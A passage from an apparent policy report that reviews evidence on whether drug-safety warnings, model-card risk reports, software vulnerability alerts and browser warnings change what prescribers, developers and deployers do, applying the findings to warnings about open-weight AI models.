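European evidence is similarly mixed. In *Mixed Impact of Direct Healthcare Professional Communications When Considering Proximal Outcomes*, de Vries, Denig and colleagues (2025) reviewed 60 publications on 31 letters that companies or regulators sent to health professionals. They counted an outcome as "high impact" if at least three-quarters of the analyses showed a statistically significant change in the intended direction. Only 30 of 103 outcomes qualified, and even those changes may have been small.

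### New patients and existing patients

Warnings seem to discourage doctors from starting patients on a drug more than they lead patients to stop taking it. In March 2020 the FDA announced a boxed warning about depression, aggression and suicidal thoughts for the asthma drug montelukast. *Changes in the Use of Montelukast for Asthma* (Shanmugam, Kesselheim and colleagues, 2026) followed commercially insured Americans with asthma from October 2017 to December 2022. The monthly groups it describes each included about 590,000 to 750,000 people.

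Before the warning, about 5.8 of every 1,000 patients not taking montelukast started it each month. After the warning, that rate immediately fell by 1.7 per 1,000, or nearly 30%, and stayed down. The share of patients taking the drug barely changed at first, then declined gradually. It was 160 per 1,000 at the start of the study and about 152 at the end, a fall of roughly 5%.

The warning coincided with the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when many people saw their doctors less. To test whether the pandemic explained the fall in use, Shanmugam and colleagues looked at other non-inhaled asthma medicines. Use of those medicines kept growing, so the pandemic is a less likely explanation for the gradual decline among existing users. The comparison is less useful for judging the sudden drop in new users, because it tracked everyone taking the drugs rather than new users alone.

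Patients who stayed on montelukast may have had good reasons. Someone who has taken it for years without a change in mood has some evidence that their own risk is low, and doctors often prescribe it after other treatments have failed. Others may have stayed on it because their doctors had never heard of the warning.

European regulators advised against the painkiller diclofenac for people with certain heart and circulation problems. Doctors in Denmark, England, the Netherlands and Scotland immediately started fewer such patients on it, but some who were already taking it continued despite the advice, according to the NHS's *Impact of EU regulatory label changes for diclofenac*. A company that already runs a model in its product is like these existing patients, because heeding a new warning means giving up something that appears to work.

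### Switching to another drug

Patients who stop taking a drug usually still need treatment, so a warning's benefit depends on what they take instead. Weatherburn and colleagues found that prescribing of substitutes rose by an average of 28% after UK warnings.

Georgi, Tesch and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of safety warnings for fluoroquinolones on prescribing behaviour*, traced such switches in the German state of Saxony, using 184,134 first antibiotic prescriptions from an insurer that covers about two million people. A letter in February 2008 warned doctors that moxifloxacin, a fluoroquinolone antibiotic, could cause fatal liver damage and severe skin reactions. Moxifloxacin's share of prescriptions for pneumonia fell from 29% in 2006–2007 to 13% in 2009–2010.

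Many doctors switched to levofloxacin, a drug of the same class. After adjustment for age, sex and other illnesses, patients' chance of getting levofloxacin rose by 51% for pneumonia and by 73% for worsening bronchitis. In 2012 a letter to German doctors restricted levofloxacin for the same infections too. Its use for pneumonia then fell by 31%, and doctors prescribed more cefuroxime, another antibiotic, which German guidelines listed only as an alternative. Georgi and colleagues concluded that every warning should include advice on what to use instead.

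The study compares whole periods on either side of 2008, so the first fall also includes any effect of European restrictions announced in July 2008 and of a second German letter in January 2009. But a separate statistical search for turning points found one in early 2008 and none in 2009.

Dosing advice can have similar unintended effects. In January 2013 the FDA recommended lower doses of the sleeping pill zolpidem. Doctors moved to weaker tablets, but Morrow and colleagues found that the quantity dispensed rose so much that total use, measured in standard daily doses, was 18% higher than expected.

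Few researchers look for unintended effects. In *Unintended impact of pharmacovigilance regulatory interventions*, Lasys, Santa-Ana-Tellez and colleagues (2023) found that only 23 of 96 European studies had examined any, even though European guidelines had called for this more explicitly since 2017.

### Patients outside the warned group

When regulators warn against using a drug in one group of patients, doctors often prescribe it less to other patients too. Dusetzina and colleagues found that such warnings often led to large falls in use in the targeted group and modest falls among people who were not at risk, according to *Many Federal drug risk alerts fail to achieve the recommended changes*.

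In July 2011, regulators in Australia and the UK both warned that the diabetes drug pioglitazone might cause bladder cancer. The Australian regulator noted that men were at higher risk, and the British one urged care with elderly patients. *Pioglitazone use in Australia and the United Kingdom following drug safety advisories* (Kemp-Casey, Mintzes and colleagues, 2022) found that use fell across the population in both countries, but the fall did not show the differences by sex and age that the advice called for.

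Doctors can also cut back on a drug without protecting the people most at risk. The German antibiotic letters of 2009 and 2012 mentioned heart rhythm disturbances, but Georgi and colleagues found no sign that doctors avoided prescribing the drugs to patients with rhythm problems. De Vries and colleagues describe a hormonal acne treatment whose overall use fell after a warning, but the proportion of prescriptions going to patients who shouldn't have had it did not fall.

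### Antidepressants and youth suicide

The most serious dispute over unintended effects concerns antidepressants for children and teenagers. In October 2003 the FDA warned that the drugs might increase suicidal thoughts and behaviour in young patients, and a year later it ordered a boxed warning. Its evidence came from randomised trials, in which about 4% of young patients on an antidepressant had such thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% on a placebo. No one in those trials died by suicide.

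Antidepressant prescriptions for children and adolescents fell from 4.1 million in 2002–2003 to 2.8 million in 2006–2007, according to figures cited in *Varenicline and Nicotine Replacement Use Associated With US Food and Drug Administration* (Desai, Good and colleagues, 2019). Untreated depression can itself lead to suicide. According to Howell, in *The potential danger of unintended outcomes after FDA pediatric antidepressant warnings*, a review published in *Health Affairs* in October 2024 linked the FDA's pediatric antidepressant warnings to less mental health care, more poisonings with psychiatric drugs and more suicide deaths. The review concluded that the FDA should reconsider whether the warnings do more good than harm.

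Defenders of the warnings point out that the trials were randomised, while the evidence of harm comes from trends across whole populations. Those trends can't show whether the young people who died would have received treatment without the warnings. Critics of this evidence also object to using drug poisonings as a measure of suicide attempts, because they exclude attempts by other means and include some accidents.

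The fall in treatment is well documented. The UK regulator exempted fluoxetine when it advised against most drugs of this type for depressed children, but Weatherburn and colleagues report that fluoxetine prescribing fell too. It is still unclear whether fewer prescriptions led to more deaths. The trial result and the population trends could both be right, because a drug can cause suicidal thoughts in a few patients and still prevent suicides overall.

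### The cost of a mistaken warning

The FDA's warnings about varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking, greatly changed prescribing and turned out to be largely mistaken. In November 2007, the agency first reported suicidal thoughts and erratic behaviour among users. It issued a stronger advisory in February 2008 and added a boxed warning in July 2009. A large randomised trial published in 2016 found no significant increase in psychiatric effects compared with nicotine replacement or a placebo, and the FDA removed the boxed warning that December.

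Desai and colleagues measured the effect in two health programmes. In the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which provides health care to US veterans, the number of patients taking varenicline each quarter fell by 68.7% within a year of the 2008 advisory, from 32,581 to 10,182. In Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, prescriptions fell by 38.0%.

After newspaper reports and a hostile congressional hearing, the VHA repeated the warning several times and required doctors to assess each patient's risk of suicide before prescribing. These extra steps probably explain much of the gap between the two programmes, though the VHA's patients and the publicity also differed.

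Removing the boxed warning from varenicline did not quickly reverse the drop in its use. In the last quarter of 2018, two years after the FDA removed the warning, the Veterans Health Administration had 18,909 patients on the drug, 58% of the earlier peak.

Desai and colleagues estimated the harm by assuming that use in the VHA would otherwise have stayed at its 2008 level through 2016. On that assumption, 411,712 more patients would have taken the drug. If about 5% of them had quit smoking as a result, there would have been 20,544 more quitters and 454 fewer deaths over the following years.

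The figure of 454 is rough. Varenicline use was growing fast when the first warning came, so the steady level it assumes may be too low. But the patient total seems to be a sum of quarterly counts, which would count anyone who took the drug across two quarters twice. Many of the patients also switched to nicotine replacement, and a British study with two years of follow-up found no difference in deaths between users of the two treatments. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, because varenicline helps more people quit than nicotine replacement does.

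The FDA had reason to say something in 2007, because it had reports of suicides and no large trial to weigh against them. But it didn't remove the boxed warning until seven years after adding it, and a preliminary warning with a scheduled review might have done less harm.

### Drugs that stimulate red-cell production

Erythropoiesis-stimulating agents (ESAs), which make the body produce more red blood cells, are used to treat anaemia in kidney patients on dialysis and in some cancer patients whose anaemia comes from chemotherapy. In March 2007, after trials had linked high doses to heart attacks, blood clots and deaths, the FDA told doctors in a new boxed warning to use the lowest dose that would avoid blood transfusions.

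The safety warning about erythropoiesis-stimulating agents (ESAs) had no detectable overall effect on the doses given to dialysis patients. *Influence of safety warnings on ESA prescribing among dialysis patients* (Thamer, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) examined more than 200,000 Medicare patients a month for 30 months before and 30 months after the warning. The average weekly dose was 7% lower after the warning, but doses were already falling. After adjusting for that trend, the immediate drop was 882 units a week from a base of about 19,000, which chance could easily explain.

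Some clinics did respond. Doses fell by about 2,500 units a week at non-profit facilities, but did not change significantly at for-profit facilities, which treated about 80% of the patients. Money is a plausible reason why so many clinics made no change. At the time, Medicare paid for each dose, and ESAs brought in about 22% of dialysis facilities' income. However, doses fell at one of the two big for-profit chains and rose at the largest non-profit one.

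Doctors also adjusted doses to how anaemic their patients were. Doses fell by 4,744 units a week for patients with the most red cells, who had the least to gain from the drug. They rose for the most anaemic patients, perhaps because the FDA had stressed the need to avoid transfusions.

In cancer care, the FDA went further and, from March 2010, required doctors to discuss the risks with each patient and document the patient's consent. *End of an era of administering erythropoiesis stimulating agents* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2020) followed cancer patients in the veterans' system from 2005 to 2012. Among anaemic chemotherapy patients, the share on epoetin fell from 22% to 1%, and the share on darbepoetin, the other ESA, from 11% to 1%.

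The consent rule probably explains little of this decline. Use had been falling since the start of the study, dropped further around the 2007 warning, and was negligible by 2010, so the rule had little left to reduce. Payment may also help explain the difference from the dialysis result, since the dialysis clinics earned money from prescribing the drugs and the veterans' doctors did not. The consent rule may have made doctors more selective. After 2010, they waited until red cells made up about 21% of a patient's blood before starting treatment, compared with 30% earlier.

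The FDA ended the consent programme in 2017, after concluding that doctors were using the drugs appropriately. Doctors' incentives and the available alternatives therefore explain the difference between dialysis and cancer care better than documented consent does. A cancer patient's anaemia usually ends when the chemotherapy does, and a transfusion can treat it until then, while a dialysis patient may need treatment for years.

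### Repeated warnings about a dangerous drug

Cisapride, a heartburn drug, could cause fatal heart rhythm disturbances, especially in patients who took certain other medicines. The FDA issued its first alert in 1995. *FDA messages not always received* reports that doctors changed their prescribing little until the third alert, in June 1998. The manufacturer stopped ordinary US sales in 2000.

Spanish regulators had similar trouble with fast-acting fentanyl, a powerful opioid meant for sudden bursts of cancer pain that doctors were also prescribing for other kinds of pain. The Valencia region's health service reviewed patients' prescriptions twice, and the second time it also made the drug harder to prescribe for unapproved uses. Prescriptions fell steadily while those hurdles were in force and began to recover soon after they ended. They also rose after a national safety warning, probably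 because the warning had little effect and use was rebounding from the second review, according to *Impact of Three Safety Interventions Targeting Off-Label Use of Immediate-Release Fentanyl*.

In Tenerife, a first alert about the same drug also had a limited effect, but stricter measures in April 2019 and July 2021 had an immediate and substantial effect, according to *Changes in the consumption of immediate-release fentanyl between 2018 and 2022*.

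### Awareness, monitoring and harm

Most of these results are about prescribing, the easiest outcome to count. Of the 153 studies that Goedecke and colleagues (2018) reviewed, 55% measured use of the drug, 27% health outcomes, and 18% knowledge, behaviour or changes in practice.

Knowing about a drug's risks doesn't reliably change how doctors prescribe it. Valproate, an epilepsy drug, can cause serious birth defects. Researchers surveyed European doctors after a letter about this and found that most knew the risks and precautions, especially those who remembered receiving the letter. De Vries and colleagues report that the same researchers then looked at prescriptions and found that the measures had achieved little.

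Advice to monitor patients more closely has a particularly poor record. Dusetzina and colleagues found only modest, short-lived increases in testing after such advice, although use of the drug often fell. Testing hardly changed after the FDA advised blood sugar tests for people on certain antipsychotics. Monitoring requires remembering repeated tests for every patient, whereas stopping a drug takes one decision. Researchers have also studied changes in monitoring much less than changes in prescribing. De Vries and colleagues extracted results on prescribing 68 times and on monitoring six times.

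Evidence that warnings prevent harm is even weaker. Weatherburn and colleagues could reanalyse only seven health outcomes. The harms that regulators wanted to reduce fell by an average of 10%, and other harms rose by 7%. For example, warnings about one group of painkillers were meant to reduce heart attacks but could lead to more stomach bleeding. Subtracting one percentage from the other wouldn't give a net benefit, because the harms differ in kind and seriousness.

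Hoque and colleagues found no fall in blood clots or deaths among veterans with cancer, even though ESA use had almost ended. Stopping the drugs may still have helped, but the benefit would have been hard to see because cancer itself causes clots and deaths, and fewer than a quarter of the patients had been taking the drugs even at the peak. Like the fall in ESA use, a fall in downloads of a risky AI model would be weak evidence that people were coming to less harm.

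### What went with larger effects

The seriousness of a risk doesn't predict how much effect a warning will have. De Vries and colleagues compared letters about deaths, hospital admissions, disability and lesser harms, and found no relation between the seriousness of the harm and the letter's impact. Features of the warning and its setting seem to matter more, though hardly anyone has tested them one at a time.

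The evidence that warnings work better when they give specific instructions is suggestive at best. The 2004 letter on antipsychotics told Scottish doctors not to use two named drugs for behavioural symptoms of dementia and to review every patient already on a drug of that type. A 2009 notice extended the warning to all antipsychotics but mainly advised caution. It had no immediate effect, though prescribing then fell from 18.4% of patients to 13.5% over two years, mainly because doctors started fewer patients on the drugs. Morrow and colleagues also found a larger average fall after warnings with explicit advice (11% against 4%), but the difference could be due to chance. The moxifloxacin letters are evidence against the idea, because the 2008 letter described side effects without restricting use, and the more specific 2009 letter produced no further change.

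**Direct delivery.** Weatherburn and colleagues found an average fall of 47% after letters to individual doctors and 13% after notices in drug bulletins. Regulators tend to save letters for more urgent matters, which could explain part of the gap. But among warnings that restricted a drug's use, the fall was still larger after letters, at 42% against 17%. We can't separate the effects of delivery and content in the Scottish example, because the 2004 warning went to every prescriber and the 2009 one appeared in a bulletin with limited circulation.

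Warnings may change prescribing more when doctors have an alternative to offer. German doctors had several other antibiotics to choose from, and prescriptions of moxifloxacin fell by more than half. Many montelukast patients had already tried the alternatives, and most stayed on the drug. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on comparing a few very different drugs.

Dusetzina and colleagues found that repeated warnings tended to have larger but delayed effects, as with cisapride. Regulators repeat a warning when evidence builds up or when doctors ignore the first one, so the later fall in use may be due more to the evidence than to the repetition. The second moxifloxacin letter, which contained little new information about side effects, had no measurable effect.

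Two enforced steps, the VHA's suicide-risk assessments and Valencia's hurdles, both coincided with large or steady falls, though in Valencia the effect faded when the hurdles did. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reports that alerts shown while a doctor is writing a prescription improved prescribing in 8 of 13 randomised trials, compared with 50 of 56 studies with weaker designs. This difference is a good reason to discount uncontrolled results elsewhere.

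The trials give the best evidence for any of these conditions, although they cover many kinds of alert besides warnings about new risks. For an AI model, the nearest equivalent to these alerts would be a notice from the software that loads the weights. It is unclear whether such a notice would prevent harm, since ten of the 13 trials did not report what happened to patients and only two reported that patients did better.

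## Whether deployers read warnings and act on them

Nobody appears to have measured whether deployers read a new warning about an open-weight model or change how they run the model afterwards. In the closest experiments, programmers explained their choice of model better after someone gave them a clear risk report and told them to read it. People who pick models from a hub on their own mostly talk about popularity, missing information and how to get the model running. Software and browser warnings have been studied more, and people's responses to them depend heavily on whether the warning interrupts them and how much work it takes to comply.

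### Risk reports in an experiment

The best direct evidence comes from RiskRAG, a system that Rao and colleagues built to draft risk reports for AI models. It collects risks from the cards of similar models and from 649 real incidents, and a language model then adapts them to the model in question. The report ranks the risks, links them to possible uses and suggests what to do about each one.

Rao and colleagues first recruited 50 American programmers and gave them a hiring task, such as setting up a chatbot to filter applicants' résumés. The participants read either a RiskRAG report or the risk section of a real model card. They then wrote an email asking a manager to approve the model and explaining its risks, and afterwards rated both kinds of report on a five-point scale. RiskRAG scored 4.08 for clear advice on reducing risks, against 3.08 for the card, and 4.46 against 3.40 for covering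 a wide range of risks. It also scored higher for ease of understanding and relevance to the task, but chance could explain those differences. 74% of participants preferred the RiskRAG report.

A report that readers prefer isn't necessarily more accurate. Rao and colleagues found that RiskRAG's raw output included about 75% of the risks listed in well-written model cards, but only about 20% of the risks in that output matched one on the card. In a manual check of ten popular models, most of the risks RiskRAG identified were relevant, and many were missing from the original card. A later step in RiskRAG also removes irrelevant risks. Still, the programmers who rated its report as more reliable had no practical way to check it.

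In the second study, 38 programmers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals each chose between two models for describing photographs on web pages, and between another two for producing broadcast subtitles. They first chose using short descriptions. Then they read about a real failure, such as a system that had labelled a Black couple as gorillas, along with either the models' existing risk sections or RiskRAG reports. Afterwards they could change their choice and had to explain it.

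Three members of the RiskRAG team scored the explanations. After reading RiskRAG reports, programmers named more risks, suggested more remedies and weighed the trade-offs better than after reading the ordinary risk sections. Designers also named more risks and argued better. Media professionals improved too, but their improvement could be due to chance.

RiskRAG reports had little effect on whether programmers switched models. After reading them, 82% switched, compared with 76% after reading the ordinary risk sections, a difference of two people. Both percentages are surprisingly high. The researchers had deliberately paired models of similar quality, so there was no right answer, and programmers who had just read about an embarrassing failure may have taken the invitation to reconsider as a hint to switch.

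Programmers and media professionals also became less confident in their choices after reading about the risks. Their confidence fell more with RiskRAG, but the difference was not statistically significant. Some loss of confidence is probably healthy, because the participants had started with only a short description. Neither kind of report significantly changed how long people took to decide.

The format clearly affected what people understood, so these results are encouraging for anyone who wants to write a better revision. But the participants had to read the reports to complete the task, and none of them deployed anything. They were also choosing a model for the first time, which is easier than replacing one that a product already relies on.

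### How people choose models

People choosing a model for real work seem to look at its popularity before its risks. Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse*, interviewed 12 people who both used models from Hugging Face and published their own. They followed similar steps, deciding whether an existing model could do the job, looking for a suitable type, testing a few candidates on their own data and deploying the best one. Almost all said popularity was a useful guide, and several took it as a sign that other people trusted the model.

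Of the 12 people asked about difficulties, ten mentioned missing information, nine mentioned models that performed differently from what their publishers had claimed, and only three mentioned security or privacy risks. Some thought a model's maintenance mattered little because they were going to fine-tune it. People who think this way have little reason to return to the model's page to look for revisions.

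The interviews are old for this field, and 12 prolific contributors to a hub are not typical of the companies that now deploy open-weight models. Newer work describes much the same process. In *PTMPicker* (Liu, Xing and colleagues, 2025), an application developer picks one of 44 task labels on Hugging Face, sorts the results by downloads, likes or date, and then has to read the model cards one by one. *HugSelect* (Joonbakhsh, Adalı and colleagues, 2026) also criticizes hubs for mainly helping people find models by popularity. Both teams built tools to replace this process, so they had a reason to stress its faults, and neither watched deployers make real choices. HugSelect's user study asked ten people whether the tool seemed useful, but did not test whether it helped them choose better models.

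HugSelect ranks models by a weighted sum, which can also show when a warning would change a decision. Suppose a company weights quality at 0.5, low cost at 0.3 and safety at 0.2, and gives two models a score out of ten on each.

| | Quality (0.5) | Low cost (0.3) | Safety (0.2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A before the warning | 8 | 9 | 8 | 8.3 |
| Model A after the warning | 8 | 9 | 3 | 7.3 |
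| Model B | 8 | 5 | 8 | 7.1 |

The company has read the warning, understood it and believed it, and has cut model A's safety score from 8 to 3. It still prefers model A because model B costs too much. The warning would change the decision only if the company gave safety more weight, or if somebody offered a cheaper alternative.

A model's popularity isn't a reliable substitute for checking how well it performs. In *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025), a German sentiment classifier ranked 12th by downloads but 266th on an easy test. Well-documented models didn't always perform well either.

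The questions users post on the hub are another clue to what they care about. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Meet Users*, sorted 662 discussion threads about 38 popular models, including both gpt-oss models and DeepSeek-R1. Access and licensing came up in 137 threads, running or deploying the model in 121, and bias and content moderation in four. Users could have asked about the safety information in model cards, since Chae and colleagues found safety-specific fields in three-quarters of the most popular ones. However, a deployer who understood a warning may have had no question, and a company that found a serious problem might not discuss it in public.

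The evidence on whether people read model cards is mostly opinion. One interviewee in *Interactive Model Cards* (2022) said that some people read all the documentation while others turn to it only when they run into trouble, and wondered "how many people are going to read through all this in advance". Much of the other research on model cards is about the people who write them. In *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (2023), Bhat, Coursey and colleagues tested a writing tool on 16 people, and *Navigating Uncertainties* (2025) describes interviews with developers about how they decide what to disclose.

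### Better cards and more downloads

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on whether adding detailed model cards to real models changes their downloads. The team chose 42 fairly popular models on Hugging Face that had no card or a very short one. A Hugging Face employee on the team wrote a detailed card for each, averaging about 600 words and 40 minutes' work. The team added 26 of the cards in one week of November 2022 and the other 16 the next week, and compared downloads in the three weeks before and after. It also tracked 92 similar models whose cards it left alone, as a comparison group.

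The analysis is called difference-in-differences:

downloads = β₀ + β₁ × treated + β₂ × after + β₃ × treated × after

Here "treated" is 1 for models that got a new card and 0 for the others, and "after" is 1 for the weeks after the change. Liang and colleagues first divided each model's downloads by its own earlier average, so that a few very popular models would not dominate the result. β₂ is the change shared by all the models, such as a drop in downloads during a slow week, and β₃ is the extra change in the models with new cards.

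In the second batch, downloads rose by 29%, with a plausible range from 11% to 48%, while the comparison models showed no significant change. In the first batch, downloads rose by 2.2% for models with new cards and 2.4% for those without, so the cards made no visible difference. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday hid the effect in the first batch. This explanation isn't very convincing, because the second batch's three weeks also included Thanksgiving, and the comparison models were measured over the same holiday. A simple average over all 42 models gives a rise of about 12%, but giving more weight to the more precise first batch lowers it to about 3%.

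Even a clear rise in downloads would not show that anyone had read about a risk, because the new cards also explained what the models were for and how to use them, which could easily attract users. The result mainly reassures developers, since a full card, presumably including its section on limitations, did not drive users away. But a general section on limitations is much milder than a notice that a model leaks private documents.

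Wu and colleagues published a much larger observational study in November 2026. They trained a program to tell popular models from unpopular ones by features such as card length, file size and links to code. Shown one of each, it scored the popular model higher about 86% of the time when they measured popularity by downloads, and 85% when they measured it by likes. Card length was the most useful feature for both measures. When they shuffled the card lengths among the models, the program's performance fell by 3.5 percentage points for downloads and 6.7 for likes.

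Long cards don't necessarily make models popular. Large companies tend to write longer cards, and many people will download their models whatever the cards contain. Wu and colleagues also didn't measure risk sections separately, so much of the extra length could be code examples and benchmark tables.

| Study | Reading | Understanding | Choice of model | Safer deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues, first study | Required by the task | Participants' own ratings | Not measured | Not measured |
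| Rao and colleagues, second study | Required by the task | Measured from written explanations | Measured in an invented task | Not measured |
| Jiang and colleagues | Not measured | Not measured | Described in interviews | Not measured |
| Joonbakhsh and colleagues | Not measured | Not measured | Opinions of a selection tool | Not measured |
| Liang and colleagues | Not measured | Not measured | Downloads only | Not measured |
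| Wu and colleagues | Not measured | Not measured | Downloads and likes only | Not measured |

### Chinese models after official warnings

The nearest thing to a real-world test is the spread of Chinese open-weight models among American companies after US officials had warned about them. In 2025, the House select committee on China published a critical report on DeepSeek. The chairs of two committees later cited it in a letter to Airbnb, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models*. That autumn, CAISI, a US agency, published the results of its own tests of DeepSeek's models. Its most quoted finding was that agents built on them were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those built on American models. The think tank CNAS (2026) repeated the figure the following June.

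Companies adopted Chinese models anyway. American executives had barely noticed these models before 2025, according to The Free Press' *How China Is Stealing America's AI* (2026), but by September 2026 Airbnb and Coinbase were using them. Developers around the world also built on them. Luong's *Two Loops* (2026) reported that Alibaba's Qwen models had more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face by March 2026, the most of any model family.

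The two committees announced a joint investigation in April (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks*, 2026). Their November report focused on Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which owns the coding tool Cursor. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the three companies were using Chinese models for customer assistance, coding projects and taking inventory.

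The House Homeland Security Committee attributes the adoption of Chinese models to low cost, easy customisation and performance close to that of the best models, and adds that no American open-weight model competes on both price and performance. The chairs had already acknowledged similar reasons in a July letter to DoorDash, published in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026). In *Cheaper, open and intelligent*, Chan and O'Brien (2026) also attribute the models' growing popularity in America to affordability and efficiency.

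Growth in a model's use after a warning doesn't show that the warning had no effect. Suppose the number of companies using a model would have doubled in a year without a warning, from 100 to 200, and that the warning put off one in ten of those 200. Use would then have risen to 180, and an observer who saw 80% growth might never notice the 20 companies that stayed away. Drug researchers can estimate such a shortfall from prescription records, but nobody has similar records for downloaded models.

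Chinese developers also released stronger models at the same time, and companies that began using Qwen or Kimi might reasonably have thought that a test of DeepSeek didn't apply to them. Some companies may have read CAISI's findings and added safeguards, in which case the warning would have worked without reducing adoption. Others may have discounted the warnings because they came from politicians who plainly wanted companies to buy American. Companies that run the weights on their own servers can often dismiss worries about sending data to China, though not the finding about malicious instructions.

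The House chairs compare this with telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. The House intelligence committee warned about it in 2012, but carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was affordable and worked. Congress later had to pay to have it removed. Here too, nobody knows how much more equipment the carriers would have bought without the warning. Still, both cases suggest that a warning alone has little effect when the product is cheap, works well and has no competitive substitute.

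### Known flaws in ordinary software

Programmers' responses to security flaws are much easier to count. In December 2021, a flaw known as Log4Shell became public. It was in Log4j, a free component that records what a Java program does, and an attacker could take over a server by getting it to record a particular line of text. Governments issued urgent warnings, newspapers around the world covered the story, and free fixes were soon available.

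Soon after the Log4j vulnerability was disclosed, almost half of Log4j downloads were still of vulnerable versions, according to ITPro's *Nearly half of all Log4j downloads remain critically vulnerable*. By 2025 the share had fallen to about 13%, which was still some 40 million downloads in a year, according to Sonatype's *Exploring Unnecessary Risk*. Of all the vulnerable components that people downloaded, about 95% already had a safer version.

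The warnings therefore reached many people, but years later a sizeable minority still had not acted. The share ranged from 9% in the US to 28% in China and 29% in India, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Log4Shell Downloaded 40 Million Times in 2025*. Sonatype blames programmers who choose a component once and never check it again, components buried inside other components, and the habit of choosing components for popularity rather than security. All three problems have close equivalents among open-weight models. Sonatype sells tools that find vulnerable components, so it has an interest in making the problem look large.

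Download counts also overstate the number of careless people. One forgotten server that rebuilds the same program every hour would download the old version 8,760 times a year. Sonatype's *2026 State of the Software Supply Chain* (2026) acknowledges that automated and repeated downloads inflate the totals. Download counts for AI models are inflated in the same way.

Programmers respond better to alerts that appear where they work. In *Do Developers Update Their Library Dependencies?*, Kula, German and colleagues (2018) found that most of the projects they examined kept outdated components, and that 69% of the programmers they asked about a vulnerable component had not known about the vulnerability. Mirhosseini and Parnin (2017) studied 7,470 GitHub projects, some of which used software that automatically proposes updates. These projects updated their components 1.6 times as often as projects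 without such a tool. Even so, programmers accepted only about a third of the proposals, and they worried most about updates that would break their programs.

Programmers seem to act on security alerts more readily than on routine ones. Alfadel, Costa and colleagues (2021), in *On the Use of Dependabot Security Pull Requests*, examined proposals by GitHub's Dependabot tool to replace components that had known vulnerabilities. Programmers accepted about 65% of them, often within a day. Projects that use these tools may already care more about security, so the figures probably overstate how well the same alerts would work elsewhere.

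These tools also automate most of the update. Dependabot names the vulnerable component, prepares the change and lets the project's automatic tests run, so a programmer may only need to approve it. A deployer who receives a notice about a language model usually has to decide whether the problem matters, change the prompts or filters, and test the whole product again. Even a well-delivered model warning would probably get a response rate below 65%, unless it came with a filter or setting that deployers could switch on. On the other hand, a typical application has hundreds of software components and perhaps one or two AI models, so a deployer has fewer model warnings to keep up with.

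### Browser warnings

Web browsers provide the clearest evidence that a warning's form affects whether people heed it. In *You've Been Warned*, Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008) sent 60 people simulated phishing emails with links to fake websites. For some participants, the browser blocked the fake page until they made a choice, and 79% of them heeded the warning. Others saw a small message that didn't interrupt them, and only one heeded it. A revised model card is even easier to miss than that message.

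People also behave this way outside the laboratory. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) analysed more than 25 million warnings shown to Chrome and Firefox users. Users ignored about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and about a quarter of Chrome's. Warnings about a site's security certificate often appear on harmless sites, and users ignored a third of these in Firefox and 70% in Chrome. One possible reason for the difference is that Firefox could remember which sites a user had decided to trust, so its users saw fewer repeated warnings.

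Technical skill didn't make people more likely to follow warnings. Linux users, who are often programmers, ignored phishing warnings more often than Windows users did. They may have judged the risk correctly, or they may have been overconfident. Either way, a developer shouldn't assume that deployers who understand the technology will follow a warning.

### Noticing, understanding, believing and acting

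Psychologists usually describe a warning as passing through stages. In a widely used version by Michael Wogalter, a source sends a warning through a channel, and the recipient has to notice it, understand it, believe it, and be motivated enough to act. Later stages can affect earlier ones, because someone who already believes a product is safe pays less attention to its warnings. A deployer who has run a model for a year without trouble is in this position.

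Argo and Main (2004), in *Meta-Analyses of the Effectiveness of Warning Labels*, combined the results of earlier experiments separately for several of these stages. Vivid design, the label's position, people's familiarity with the product and the effort or expense of complying had effects that differed from stage to stage. A change that helps people notice a warning may not lead more of them to follow it. For example, a red box at the top of a model card could help deployers notice a warning, but it wouldn't lower the price of the alternative.

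Even a little extra effort can keep people from following a warning. Wogalter, Allison and McKenna (1989), in *Effects of Cost and Social Influence on Warning Compliance*, had people carry out a chemistry exercise whose instructions told them to wear a mask and gloves. Most did so when the equipment was within reach, but few did when they had to go and get it, although the warning and the danger were the same. What others in the room did also influenced people, which suggests that a deployer may wait to see whether similar companies respond.

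Warnings become less effective with repetition. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues followed people for three weeks as app-permission warnings appeared on their phones. People heeded the warnings less over time, but the decline was smaller when the warnings kept changing their appearance. The safer lesson for developers is to send fewer notices.

Most of this research concerns one person who faces an immediate danger and can act alone. In a company, the engineer who notices a warning may not be allowed to replace the model, and the manager who can replace it may never see the warning. The stages then have to succeed for several people in turn. A named owner for each deployed model is therefore more valuable, although nobody seems to have tested whether having one improves the response.

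### What nobody has measured for deployers

Only guesses are available now for how many deployers return to a model's page after downloading it. Hugging Face could presumably estimate this from its own traffic by counting the accounts that downloaded a model and viewed its card again within a month of an important revision. The estimate would miss people who read a copy elsewhere and include people who opened the page without reading it, but it would be better than guessing.

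Researchers also haven't tested whether deployers can use a warning once they have read it. A simple test would be to show engineers a notice and a description of their own system, then ask whether the notice applies and what they would change. RiskRAG's studies show that such an experiment is practical. It would be more informative if the participants were responsible for a real product and some of the notices concerned a derivative rather than the original model.

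The growing use of AI coding tools may also affect whether deployers read warnings and act on them. Brian Fox, Sonatype's technology chief, warns that AI can spread mistakes when it relies on old training data instead of current information. A coding agent that chooses an open-weight model based only on its training data would miss a risk discovered after its training ended. But an agent that looks up the current model card might be more likely than a busy engineer to read all of it. No one has measured either effect for risk disclosures.

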